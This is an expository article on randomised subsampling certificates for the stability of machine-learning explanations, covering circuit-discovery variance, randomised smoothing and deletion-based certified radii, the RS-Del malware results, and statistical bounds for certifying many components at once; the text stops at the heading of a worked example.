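# Randomised subsampling certificates for explanations of machine learning models

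## What is a certificate for an explanation?

A subsampling certificate is a proof, valid with a stated confidence, that an algorithm's output stays the same when a bounded part of its input changes. To obtain one, a user runs the algorithm on many random subsets of the input and counts how often each answer occurs. Researchers developed the technique to protect classifiers from tampered inputs. More recently, they have applied it to explanations, which are accounts extracted from a machine learning model to find out why it produced a given output.

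A feature attribution is a common form of explanation that scores each feature of an input by its importance to a prediction. If a model labels a photograph "stop sign", the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the attribution might give high scores to the red octagon and low scores to the sky behind it. LIME, a widely used method, gets its scores by fitting a simpler model that approximates the original near a particular input. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) classes this as a local interpretation because it covers a single case. A global interpretation ranks features by their relevance to all of a model's predictions, as when a geneticist uses a fitted model to list the genes that matter most for a disease. Users often keep only the top-scoring features, which gives an explanation mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks the selected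 features.

A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour of a model. Looking for circuits is a central activity of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vision model that recognises crocodiles. Its circuit might consist of filters that respond to scales, sharp teeth and long snouts, plus the neurons in later layers that connect them. Each neuron or connection (an "edge") that the circuit could include is called a component. To find the circuit, a researcher collects a concept dataset, here a set of crocodile photographs, then runs a discovery algorithm that scores every component on those photographs and discards those with low scores. The circuit therefore depends on the photographs as well as on the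 network. If enough of the photographs contain a bird, a neuron that responds to birds can end up in the crocodile circuit, and the paper shows such a neuron for the class "African crocodile".

### How much explanations change

A proof of stability would be unnecessary if explanations were already stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the stability of circuits in three small language models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) on three standard tasks. The tasks are choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun, completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year, and working out which of two named people receives something. Their main discovery algorithm, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one edge carried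 the activation from an altered prompt instead of its own. It combines these estimates over the dataset and keeps the edges with the largest scores.

For the resampling test, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by bootstrap. This means sampling at random with replacement, so each new dataset repeats some of the original examples and leaves out roughly 37% of them. They compared the resulting circuits pair by pair with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. The mean was 0.561, and individual values ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on the years task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verbs. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach 0.8 before anyone reports it as stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task for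 which they list values, only one reaches that threshold.

Some of these low scores are less alarming than they look, partly because the circuits were small. The instruction-tuned Llama's circuits for the recipient task had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings, and replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75. They were also poor circuits, since their answers in the bootstrap test differed from the full model's on about 69% of inputs. But GPT-2 small's circuits disagreed with the full model on only 11% of inputs for the same task, and their overlap was still just 0.67. A bootstrap redraw is also a large change to a dataset, so a low score here does not by itself prove that swapping one or two examples would alter a circuit.

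The variation comes partly from the model. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact causal effect of each edge on each input, and the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. A better discovery algorithm would not remove that variation. With EAP, the simpler approximation on which EAP-IG is based, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Small differences in score can then determine which edges pass the cut-off and are kept in the circuit. When they varied the data and the algorithm's settings together and collected 330 circuits, 464 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small appeared at least once, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A certificate also starts from counts of how often each component recurs across runs.

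In their tests, rewording the prompts reduced overlap less than bootstrapping did, with a mean overlap of 0.799. (They did not reword the prompts for the verb task. On the five combinations that both tests cover, the bootstrap mean is only 0.43, so the gap is wider than the overall averages suggest.) Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a far larger effect of wording. They extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-task prompts, written from different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

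In one of Wu and colleagues' pairs, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" has 754. They share about 164 edges, an overlap of 0.126. In the full model, the right verb form for the teachers sentence is more probable than the wrong one by 0.12. When Wu and colleagues ran that sentence through the senators circuit, the wrong form became more probable by 0.22.

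The two studies don't really conflict. Méloux and colleagues pool scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, which smooths out differences between sentences. Wu and colleagues look at one sentence at a time, and their templates differ in grammar as well as phrasing. Better scoring helps with resampling but not with changes in wording. On four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, CEAP, gave overlaps that matched or exceeded those of EAP-IG, but they also used CEAP to get the template results. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal"; the ICML 2026 abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible.

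Feature rankings have a similar problem. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested global interpretations on 25 benchmark datasets of tabular data, averaging over 100 repeats. For feature rankings, each repeat split the data afresh into training and test parts, and the score measured how well the resulting lists of top features agreed. They report that interpretations were notably less stable than the predictions they were meant to explain. On a set of DNA sequencing data, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9 for agreement with itself across splits, while every other method scored below 0.3. On three of the datasets, the stability of the rankings differed widely even though all the models were more than 90% accurate. However, each new split requires training a new model, so a ranking may change because the model did, whereas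 the circuit studies and the certificates hold the model fixed.

### From noisy copies to a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, the method behind these certificates, comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly, sometimes invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, adapted differential privacy, which randomises computations on a database so that altering one row changes the distribution of answers only by a bounded amount. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the rows, and obtained what was, as far as they knew, the first certified defence to work on large networks and on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness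 via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight bound without the privacy argument. Their procedure runs any classifier on many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most frequent class. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than $r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and length is Euclidean. With $\sigma = 0.5$, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of about 0.64, while 60% and 40% give only 0.13. The method suits large networks because the proof assumes nothing about the inner workings of the classifier. However, smoothing lowers accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that did best at radius 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images, and was both right and certified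 at that radius on 49%.

The scheme's output need not be a class label. Anani and colleagues apply it to circuits, randomly deleting examples instead of adding Gaussian noise. The *base algorithm* is the original circuit discovery method, run as a black box on each random subset of the crocodile photographs. The *smoothed algorithm* collects the resulting circuits and decides by vote whether to include each component. It includes a neuron that appears in nearly every circuit and excludes one that appears in almost none. Otherwise the vote is not decisive and the result is an *abstention*, a refusal to certify the component either way. In the crocodile example, the smoothed algorithm includes a neuron for teeth and abstains on the bird neuron.

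A *certificate* is a guarantee, at a stated confidence, that the decisions about the certified components hold for every dataset within a stated distance of the original. The distance between datasets is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of examples into another. The *certified radius*, $r$, is the largest number of changes that the certificate covers. At $r = 5$, a user could add three photographs, remove one and exchange another, and every neuron certified as in or out would stay that way, even if the user chose the photographs maliciously. A certificate is a stronger kind of statement than a bootstrap average because it covers the worst case, while the average only describes typical redraws, but the certificate applies to far smaller changes.

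The guarantee covers only the smoothed algorithm. Rerunning the base algorithm on the edited photographs may well give a different circuit, and that would not contradict the certificate. The certificate holds only with a certain confidence because nobody can run the base algorithm on every subset (100 photographs have $2^{100}$ subsets). The user has to draw a sample of subsets instead, and an unlucky sample can yield a wrong certificate. The failure probability, $\alpha$, is the highest chance of a wrong certificate that the user allows.

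### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area use "stable", "robust" and "certified" for guarantees that concern different things.

Certified Circuits guarantees that the explanation stays the same when the input to the circuit discovery algorithm changes. That input is the concept dataset, so the random subsets consist of whole examples, such as photographs or prompts. The guarantee does not cover faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. For example, an algorithm that returned the same circuit for every task would be perfectly stable. Wu and colleagues raise this worry about the Jaccard index, and they check that CEAP's circuits also reproduce the model's behaviour.

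Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, instead seek a guarantee that the prediction stays the same when features are added to a fixed explanation. Suppose that an attribution selects the red octagon in a photograph, and that the classifier still answers "stop sign" when it receives only the octagon. The guarantee is that restoring other patches of the photograph, up to a certain number, will not change the answer. The base algorithm is now the classifier, and the random subsets consist of the features of one input. Xue and colleagues prove relaxed versions of this property for models whose output changes at a limited rate as features are removed, and their smoothing method turns any classifier into such a model. The mask of selected features can come from LIME, SHAP (which divides the credit for a prediction among the features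 by a rule from game theory) or any other attribution method. A mask that selects the whole photograph satisfies the guarantee trivially, because there is nothing left to add, so the guarantee is useful only for small masks.

A guarantee can also concern detection, meaning that the explanation reveals the features an attacker changed. For example, a spammer might replace a few words in an email so that a filter lets it through. An analyst who asks for the most important words would want the replacements to be among them. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) works with the random subspace method, a defence that classifies many random subsets of an input's features, in this case words, and combines the results. It reuses these classifications to score each word, so it needs little extra computation. It is designed to withstand explanation-preserving attacks, in which the attacker changes the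 prediction but keeps the explanation looking the same. An explanation that stays the same when the input changes is therefore a danger to the analyst, whereas Anani and colleagues set out to guarantee this same stability for circuits.

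## Why does random deletion limit how far an answer can change?

Suppose two datasets of 100 photographs differ only in photograph 7. To draw a random subset, we flip a biased coin for each photograph and discard the photograph if the coin lands tails. The chance of tails is the *deletion probability*, $p_{\text{del}}$. We use the same 100 flips for both datasets. If the seventh coin lands tails, both datasets lose photograph 7 and the remaining subsets are identical. The base algorithm then gives the same answer on both, provided that the two runs also share any random choices the algorithm makes. The answers can therefore differ only when the seventh coin lands heads, which has probability $1 - p_{\text{del}}$.

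The *vote share* of an answer, such as "this neuron belongs in the circuit", is the probability that the base algorithm gives that answer on a random subset. Replacing one photograph can change the vote share by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}$. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ the limit is 0.4, so a neuron with 95% of the votes on the original dataset still has at least 55% after the replacement and keeps its majority.

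This is a coupling argument, which compares two random processes by running both on the same source of randomness. The coins are shared only in the proof, and a user never runs anything on the edited copy. Each dataset's vote share does not depend on how the draws are paired. The bound holds whichever photograph changes and whatever replaces it, so it covers malicious edits as well as accidental ones.

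With $r$ replacements, the subsets are identical whenever all $r$ replaced items are deleted. Deletions are independent, so this happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, and the vote share can change by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, two replacements could shift it by up to 0.64, enough to overturn a unanimous vote.

For replacements, no proof that treats the base algorithm as a black box can give a tighter limit. Such an algorithm could include the bird neuron in its answer for every subset containing photograph 7, and for most of the subsets without it. If photograph 7 is then replaced with one that makes the algorithm leave the neuron out, the neuron loses every vote from the subsets containing that photograph, and its vote share falls by exactly $1 - p_{\text{del}}$. Real discovery algorithms pool scores over many photographs, so one photograph will rarely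 have that much influence, but the certificate has to cover the possibility.

### Keeping a fixed number of features

An early version of the argument comes from Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They wanted to protect image classifiers from an attacker who alters a few pixels by any amount. Their scheme, randomised ablation, keeps exactly $k$ of an image's $d$ pixels and blanks the rest, instead of flipping a coin for each one. If the attacker has changed $\rho$ pixels, a random selection contains at least one of them with probability

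$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \bigg/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections that miss every changed pixel. On those selections, the base classifier receives the same input from the original and altered images, so no class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$ of the vote.

The elements need not be single pixels. Suppose a photograph consists of a 14 by 14 grid of patches, so $d = 196$, and the scheme keeps $k = 20$ of them. If $\rho = 3$ patches change, the chance that all three are among the 176 blanked patches is

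$$\frac{176}{196} \times \frac{175}{195} \times \frac{174}{194} \approx 0.723,$$

which gives $\Delta \approx 0.277$. A class with a vote share above about 0.777 therefore keeps more than half the votes, whatever the three patches now contain. Flipping independent coins with the same average deletion rate gives a limit of 0.276, so the choice between the two schemes hardly affects the guarantee.

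When there are many classes, a class can win with less than half the vote. Levine and Feizi also give a second condition, under which the winner is safe if its share minus $\Delta$ exceeds the runner-up's share plus $\Delta$. In the patch example, a winner with 65% and a runner-up with 5% would pass this test (0.373 against 0.327) but fail the simpler one. However, the user then has to bound the shares of all the classes at once, which widens the margin for sampling error when there are many classes. Levine and Feizi used the simpler condition in their experiments.

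They trained their base classifiers on ablated images and encoded blanks differently from black pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, keeping 45 pixels gave a median certified radius of 8 pixels and an accuracy of 96.7%. The median radius was 7 pixels on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 16 on ImageNet. Smoothing reduced accuracy only a little on the digits but much more on photographs, where it fell from 93.0% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 61.0% on ImageNet. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but choosing how many pixels to keep still involves a trade-off. With only 5 pixels of each digit, the MNIST classifier was right 32% of the time and had no useful certificate. With 100 pixels it was right 98.8% of the time, but the median radius fell to 4 because a larger selection is more likely to include a changed pixel.

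Blanking pixels also worked better than replacing them with random values. Levine and Feizi compared their results with those of a concurrent method that used random values, which had median radii of 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. When random values are used instead of blanks, a classifier cannot distinguish them from real pixels. Levine and Feizi estimated that, for an ImageNet-sized image, their ablated samples carried more than twice as much information about the original as the noisy ones, even with slightly fewer pixels kept.

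The certificates were also conservative. An existing attack on the MNIST classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, whereas the proof covered changes to 8. The gap may exist partly because the attack was weak and partly because the proof has to hold in the worst case.

### Insertions and removals

Changing a pixel leaves the others in place, but inserting a byte at the start of a file moves every later byte along by one, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. Edit distance counts the insertion as a single change. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proved a certificate for edit distance in malware detection, where an attacker can add, remove and overwrite bytes to make a malicious program look harmless. The method, whose name is short for randomised deletion, flips an independent coin for each element, as in the photograph example.

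It seems natural that a defence against insertions and substitutions should itself insert and substitute at random. Huang and colleagues call this a misconception. The guarantee only requires that two inputs a few edits apart produce similar distributions of random subsets, and deletion is enough for that. Take the sequence ABCD:

- An attacker inserts X to make ABXCD. If X's coin lands tails, the rest of the sequence matches the original.
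- An attacker removes C to make ABD. If C's coin lands tails in the original, the two match again.
- An attacker replaces C with X to make ABXD. Let C and X share one coin, and tails removes both.

Each edit involves only one random choice to keep or delete a token, so after $r$ edits of any kind the subsequences match with probability at least $p_{\text{del}}^r$. The limit for substitutions therefore applies to any mixture of edits. Deletion also has a practical advantage, because the base classifier runs on shorter inputs.

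Huang and colleagues reach this result by another method, which gives tighter bounds for some kinds of edit. Randomised smoothing usually relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes the most powerful way to tell two probability distributions apart. Here it identifies the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote share. The method ranks all possible noisy inputs by how much more likely each is to come from the original input than from the altered one. The worst classifier votes for the winning answer on the inputs at the top of this ranking, so that answer loses most of its support when the attacker makes the change. For Gaussian noise on images, the ranking depends only on position along the line between the two inputs, which leads to a simple formula.

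The list is very hard to work with for sequences, because one subsequence can arise in several ways (dropping either A from AAB leaves AB) and the altered sequences within a given edit distance differ in length and alignment. Huang and colleagues judge these difficulties insurmountable. They note that unordered collections are easier, and that a certificate for three-dimensional point clouds does use the lemma.

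Their replacement is the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of elements that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. For ABCD and ABXD, it is ABD. In the proof, the original sequence has $n$ elements, the altered sequence has $n'$, and their longest common subsequence has $\ell$.

A draw that keeps $m$ elements, all from the common subsequence, has probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,n-m}(1-p_{\text{del}})^m$ under the original sequence and $p_{\text{del}}^{\,n'-m}(1-p_{\text{del}})^m$ under the altered one. The second probability is $p_{\text{del}}^{\,n'-n}$ times the first for every $m$. The base classifier receives the same elements in both cases and returns the same answer, so the votes from all the shared draws scale by this factor.

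Next, find how many votes the shared draws must supply. A draw from the original is shared when the $n-\ell$ elements outside the common subsequence all drop out, which has probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,n-\ell}$. Let $\mu$ be the winning vote share on the original. In the worst case every other draw voted for the winner, which leaves at least $\mu - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,n-\ell})$ from the shared draws. Finally, assume that the winner gets nothing from the draws that only the altered sequence can produce. Its vote share $\mu'$ on the altered sequence then satisfies

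$$\mu' \;\ge\; p_{\text{del}}^{\,n'-n}\left(\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,n-\ell}\right).$$

The appendix of *RS-Del* has a minus sign before the last term, but the plus sign in the main text is correct. Huang and colleagues call the bound loose because it discards some terms. But when the elements are all distinct and the attacker substitutes new ones, the bound discards nothing that a black-box proof could recover, as the case of photograph 7 shows.

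If an attacker only adds $a$ elements, the common subsequence is the whole original, and the bound becomes $\mu' \ge p_{\text{del}}^{\,a}\,\mu$. If the attacker only removes $b$ elements, it becomes $\mu' \ge 1 - (1-\mu)/p_{\text{del}}^{\,b}$. If the attacker only substitutes $s$ elements, it becomes $\mu' \ge \mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,s}$. Requiring each bound to be at least one half, the majority threshold for a two-way vote, gives the certified radii below. The last column uses a winning share of 95% and a deletion probability of 0.9.

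| Changes to the original input | Row in the *RS-Del* table | Certified radius for a two-way vote | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions only | del | $\left\lfloor \log\frac{1}{2\mu} \big/ \log p_{\text{del}} \right\rfloor$ | 6 |
| Removals only | ins | $\left\lfloor \log\left(2(1-\mu)\right) \big/ \log p_{\text{del}} \right\rfloor$ | 21 |
| Additions and removals | del, ins | $\left\lfloor \log\frac{1}{2\mu} \big/ \log p_{\text{del}} \right\rfloor$ | 6 |
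| Substitutions, alone or with other edits | any row with sub | $\left\lfloor \log(1.5-\mu) \big/ \log p_{\text{del}} \right\rfloor$ | 5 |

The labels in the second column seem reversed because *RS-Del* counts the edits that turn the altered sequence back into the original. Undoing an insertion takes a deletion, so the "del" row covers an attacker who inserts. The rows are easy to confuse, partly because the paper describes the attacker's edits in the opposite direction. Someone who used the "ins" row for insertions would claim a radius of 21 in the example, when the proof supports only 6.

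In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extended the method to more than two classes and labelled the rows by the attacker's operations. These labels work because they assume the classifier has received a text that may already have been altered, and they ask about the unseen original. A researcher who has the original dataset and wants to know what later edits could do instead needs the first column of the table above.

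Removals are much easier to certify than additions because every subset of the smaller dataset was also a subset of the original, so the original vote already counted it. If every subset gave the same answer in that vote, no number of removals can change the result.

### The ceiling on the radius

Most users want to cover all three kinds of edit, and for them the formula to remember is the last one:

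$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

The radius comes from requiring $\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \ge \tfrac12$ and solving for $r$. (The logarithm of $p_{\text{del}}$ is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality.) With a vote share of $\mu = 0.95$ and a deletion probability of $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the ratio is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 \approx 1.17$, which rounds down to a radius of 1. With the same vote share and a deletion probability of 0.99, the ratio is about 59.5, which gives a radius of 59. In both cases the winning answer is guaranteed to keep at least half the votes, but its share may well fall below 95%.

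In practice $\mu$ is unknown, so the user substitutes a lower bound estimated from a sample of subsets. Anani and colleagues use the same formula for circuits, replacing $\mu$ with the vote threshold that a component must exceed.

No vote share can exceed 1, so the radius can never exceed $\log 0.5 / \log p_{\text{del}}$. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ this limit is 1.36, so the certificate covers only one edit even if the base algorithm gives the same answer on every subset. Any vote share from 0.9 upwards is enough to certify that one edit. A unanimous vote certifies two edits only if $p_{\text{del}}$ is at least 0.71, because the random subset has to miss both edits at least half the time. A large radius therefore requires a high deletion probability. Agreement among the votes matters less. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, raising agreement from 95% to 100% increases the radius from 59 to 68.

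The malware experiments in *RS-Del* show how close results can come to the ceiling. Huang and colleagues trained MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes, on Windows files with random parts deleted. The table compares their results on Sleipnir2, a dataset compiled from public sources, with the ceiling that the formula implies.

| Deletion probability | Ceiling (bytes) | Median certified radius (bytes) | Accuracy |
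|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

At every setting, the median file's certified radius was at or just below the ceiling. Votes on a typical file were nearly unanimous, so the deletion probability determined the radius. Huang and colleagues report that 91% of files were both correctly classified and certified against any 128 edits. Checking every such set of edits by brute force would take more than $10^{308}$ classifier runs, while the certificate needs a few thousand.

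In a test of a commercial set of detection rules on sample programs, fewer than 128 bytes triggered each of 83% of the matches. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with edits small enough for the certificate to cover. Relative to file size, however, the median radius at 99.5% deletion was only about 0.06% of the file's length.

The ceiling depends on setting the decision threshold at one half. *RS-Del* lets the user lower the threshold, so that a file counts as malicious on a smaller share of the votes. At 99.5% deletion, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. A radius that large requires a threshold of about 5% of the votes or lower, which correspondingly reduces the guarantee for harmless files. This trade-off is sensible in malware detection, where few attackers want a harmless file to look malicious. It is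 less obviously sensible for explanations, where wrongly including a feature and wrongly leaving one out can both mislead.

### The price of heavy deletion

Heavy deletion leaves the base algorithm with little data. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, a random subset drawn from 100 photographs contains one on average, and about 37% of subsets are empty. No discovery algorithm could find a circuit from so few photographs.

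When $p_{\text{del}}$ is close to 1, the ceiling on the radius is about $0.69/(1-p_{\text{del}})$, and each subset of a dataset of $n$ elements keeps an average of $n(1-p_{\text{del}})$. The deletion probability cancels when these are multiplied, so the largest possible radius times the average subset size is about $0.69\,n$. If the base algorithm needs 20 examples to give a sensible answer, the certificate can cover changes to at most about 3.5% of the dataset, which is 3 edits for 100 examples and about 68 for 2,000. Large datasets can allow large radii, but the certified share stays small unless the algorithm can work with very few examples.

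How much deletion reduces accuracy depends on how widely the evidence is spread across the input. The Sleipnir2 classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at 99% deletion. On VTFeed, a larger collection from a live feed of submitted files, the same architecture's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at that rate, although the median radius was 68 on both datasets. A certificate can therefore look equally strong on two datasets even when the smoothed classifier is much less accurate on one of them.

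Text shows the same dependence. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues deleted 90% of the words in emails and identified spam with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 98.0% without smoothing. The median radius was 6 words, the maximum possible at that deletion rate. With the same rate on IMDB film reviews, where the task is to tell praise from criticism, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3% and the median radius was 2 words. Texts in the two datasets are about equally long, so length does not explain the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single word such as "not", which random deletion will usually remove.

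Such cases also suggest that a larger radius may not always be desirable, because the certificate treats all edits alike, including those that should change the answer. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which one substitution turns into "He hates cat". A classifier with a certified radius of 1 on the first sentence must give the second the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

One way to reduce this drawback is to delete a larger share of long inputs than of short ones. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) set the deletion probability to $1 - k/n$ for a text of $n$ words, so that about $k$ words remain whatever the length, with a minimum rate for short texts. This complicates the proof because an insertion changes the length and therefore the deletion probability. The probability of obtaining a shared subsequence then changes by a factor that depends on how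 many words it keeps, so no single factor scales all the votes. Huang and colleagues find the worst case by treating it as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different weights and values to reach a required total of one while minimising the total of the other.

On four text datasets, the adaptive rates raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods with fixed rates, and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The gains were largest for long texts. Anani and colleagues use a fixed rate for each task, but they also find that deleting enough to certify a large radius can spoil the circuits from very small concept datasets, but not those from larger ones.

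## How is a whole explanation certified from a finite number of samples?

The user cannot run the base algorithm on every subset, so they have to estimate the vote share $\mu$ from $n$ random draws. If a neuron appears in 95 of 100 circuits, its true share may be 0.95, or it may be 0.90 and the sample share came out higher by chance.

The radius formula therefore takes a lower bound on the true share, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For $x$ votes in $n$ draws it is

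$$\underline{\mu} = \inf\{\,p : \Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,p) \ge x] > \alpha\,\}.$$

The lower bound comes from testing possible values of the true share, from zero upwards, and rejecting each one that would produce $x$ or more votes with probability $\alpha$ or less. The bound is the point at which the rejections stop. With $\alpha = 0.001$, 95 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of about 0.845, 950 out of 1,000 give 0.925, and 95,000 out of 100,000 give 0.948. At a deletion probability of 0.6, a certificate for one edit requires a true share of at least 0.9, so when 95% of the votes agree, 100 draws are too few and 1,000 are enough.

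The bound is slightly conservative. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that $n$ draws can produce only $n+1$ different counts, and so only $n+1$ different bounds, which cannot match the permitted error rate $\alpha$ exactly for every possible true share. He makes the error rate exactly $\alpha$ by adding a random number to the calculation, but two users with identical votes can then get different bounds.

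Even when all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound on the share is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is less than 1. This matters a great deal with Gaussian noise, where the radius grows without limit as the share approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 draws, even if every draw gives the same vote. With random deletion, the radius has a ceiling, so extra draws soon stop increasing it. At a deletion probability of 0.6, 66 unanimous draws are enough to certify one edit, and no number of draws could certify more.

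Counting votes also discards information about how close each vote was. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) note that a classifier's 51% confidence in a class counts as much as 99% confidence. An image can therefore have a large certified radius even if the classifier was unsure on every noisy copy. Similarly, a neuron that barely passes the cut-off in each circuit gets the same vote as the top-scoring neuron. Kumar and colleagues average the confidence scores instead. Because scores are not yes-or-no outcomes, they replace the binomial bound with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the whole estimated distribution of scores at once. With 1,000 draws and $\alpha = 0.001$, that error is at most about 0.062.

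### Guessing on one sample and testing on another

Before bounding the winner's vote share, the user has to identify the winner. Picking the most frequent answer in a sample and computing its bound from the same votes can make the bound too high, because an answer may have come first partly through luck, which also inflates its count. The problem is worst when there are many possible answers. If a classifier's answers are spread across dozens of dog breeds, some breed will lead in any sample, and its share in that sample will tend to exceed its true share.

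Cohen and colleagues avoid this by drawing two samples. They use a small sample, 100 draws in their experiments, to guess the winning class. Then they discard those votes and use 100,000 fresh draws to bound the guessed class's share. The binomial calculation is valid because they fix the guess before drawing the second sample. A wrong guess doesn't weaken the guarantee, since a class that is not the true winner will almost always fail the second test, and the procedure will abstain.

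*Certified Circuits* uses the same two stages for each neuron, with "in" and "out" as the possible answers. The precaution matters less there because, at a threshold of 0.95, a neuron whose true share is near the threshold for "in" is far from the threshold for "out". Choosing between the two answers from the same votes would therefore add almost nothing to the error rate.

### Thousands of decisions at once

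An explanation consists of many decisions, one for each neuron, edge or pixel. The method for handling them comes from image segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a label such as road, car or pedestrian. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) began by showing why two simple ways to certify a segmentation fail.

One way to certify a whole labelled picture is to treat it as a single answer and take a vote across noisy copies. Changing one pixel's label produces a different answer, so hardly any two copies agree and no answer gets a majority. Another way is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius among them. A single unstable pixel, perhaps on the boundary between a car and the road, then makes the certificate for the whole picture useless.

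The procedure can abstain on individual pixels. The user chooses a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, and the smoothed model labels a pixel only if the winning label's share exceeds $\tau$. Every labelled pixel then has the same certified radius, which depends on $\tau$ and the amount of noise. The model leaves unstable pixels blank, and they do not affect the others.

With a fixed threshold, the user no longer needs the best possible lower bound for each pixel, only a standard hypothesis test of whether the share exceeds $\tau$. The null hypothesis is that the true share is $\tau$ or less. The *p-value* is the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes if the share is exactly $\tau$, the value under the null hypothesis that makes a high count most likely. A small p-value is evidence that the share exceeds $\tau$, so the procedure certifies the label.

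Running many tests can increase the chance of an error. If each of a thousand tests has a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate, together they could produce one wrong certificate on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests and requires each p-value to be below the result. The chance of even one error is then at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another, which is essential here because all the pixels or neurons share the same random draws, so their votes can be correlated.

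Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which gives the same guarantee and never certifies fewer components. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with $\alpha/N$, $\alpha/(N-1)$, $\alpha/(N-2)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. On real images the difference was usually negligible, although it reached about two percentage points in one setting. They also describe corrections that tolerate a small number of errors. In a simulation with a million components, allowing one error let them certify many more. This might be reasonable for a researcher who would accept one wrong neuron in a circuit of hundreds.

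The method worked on real street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. On 100 images, each shrunk to half its width and height before labelling, an ordinary model labelled 96% of pixels correctly. At the lowest noise level, with a radius of 0.17, a model trained on noisy images labelled 89% correctly, and its certified version labelled 88% correctly and abstained on 6%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from training for noise rather than from certification. Certifying an image took about 76 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds to label it once. On Pascal Context, a dataset with 59 classes, certified accuracy was at most 55%, compared with 77% for the ordinary model at the same image scale.

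### A worked example with 3,840 neurons

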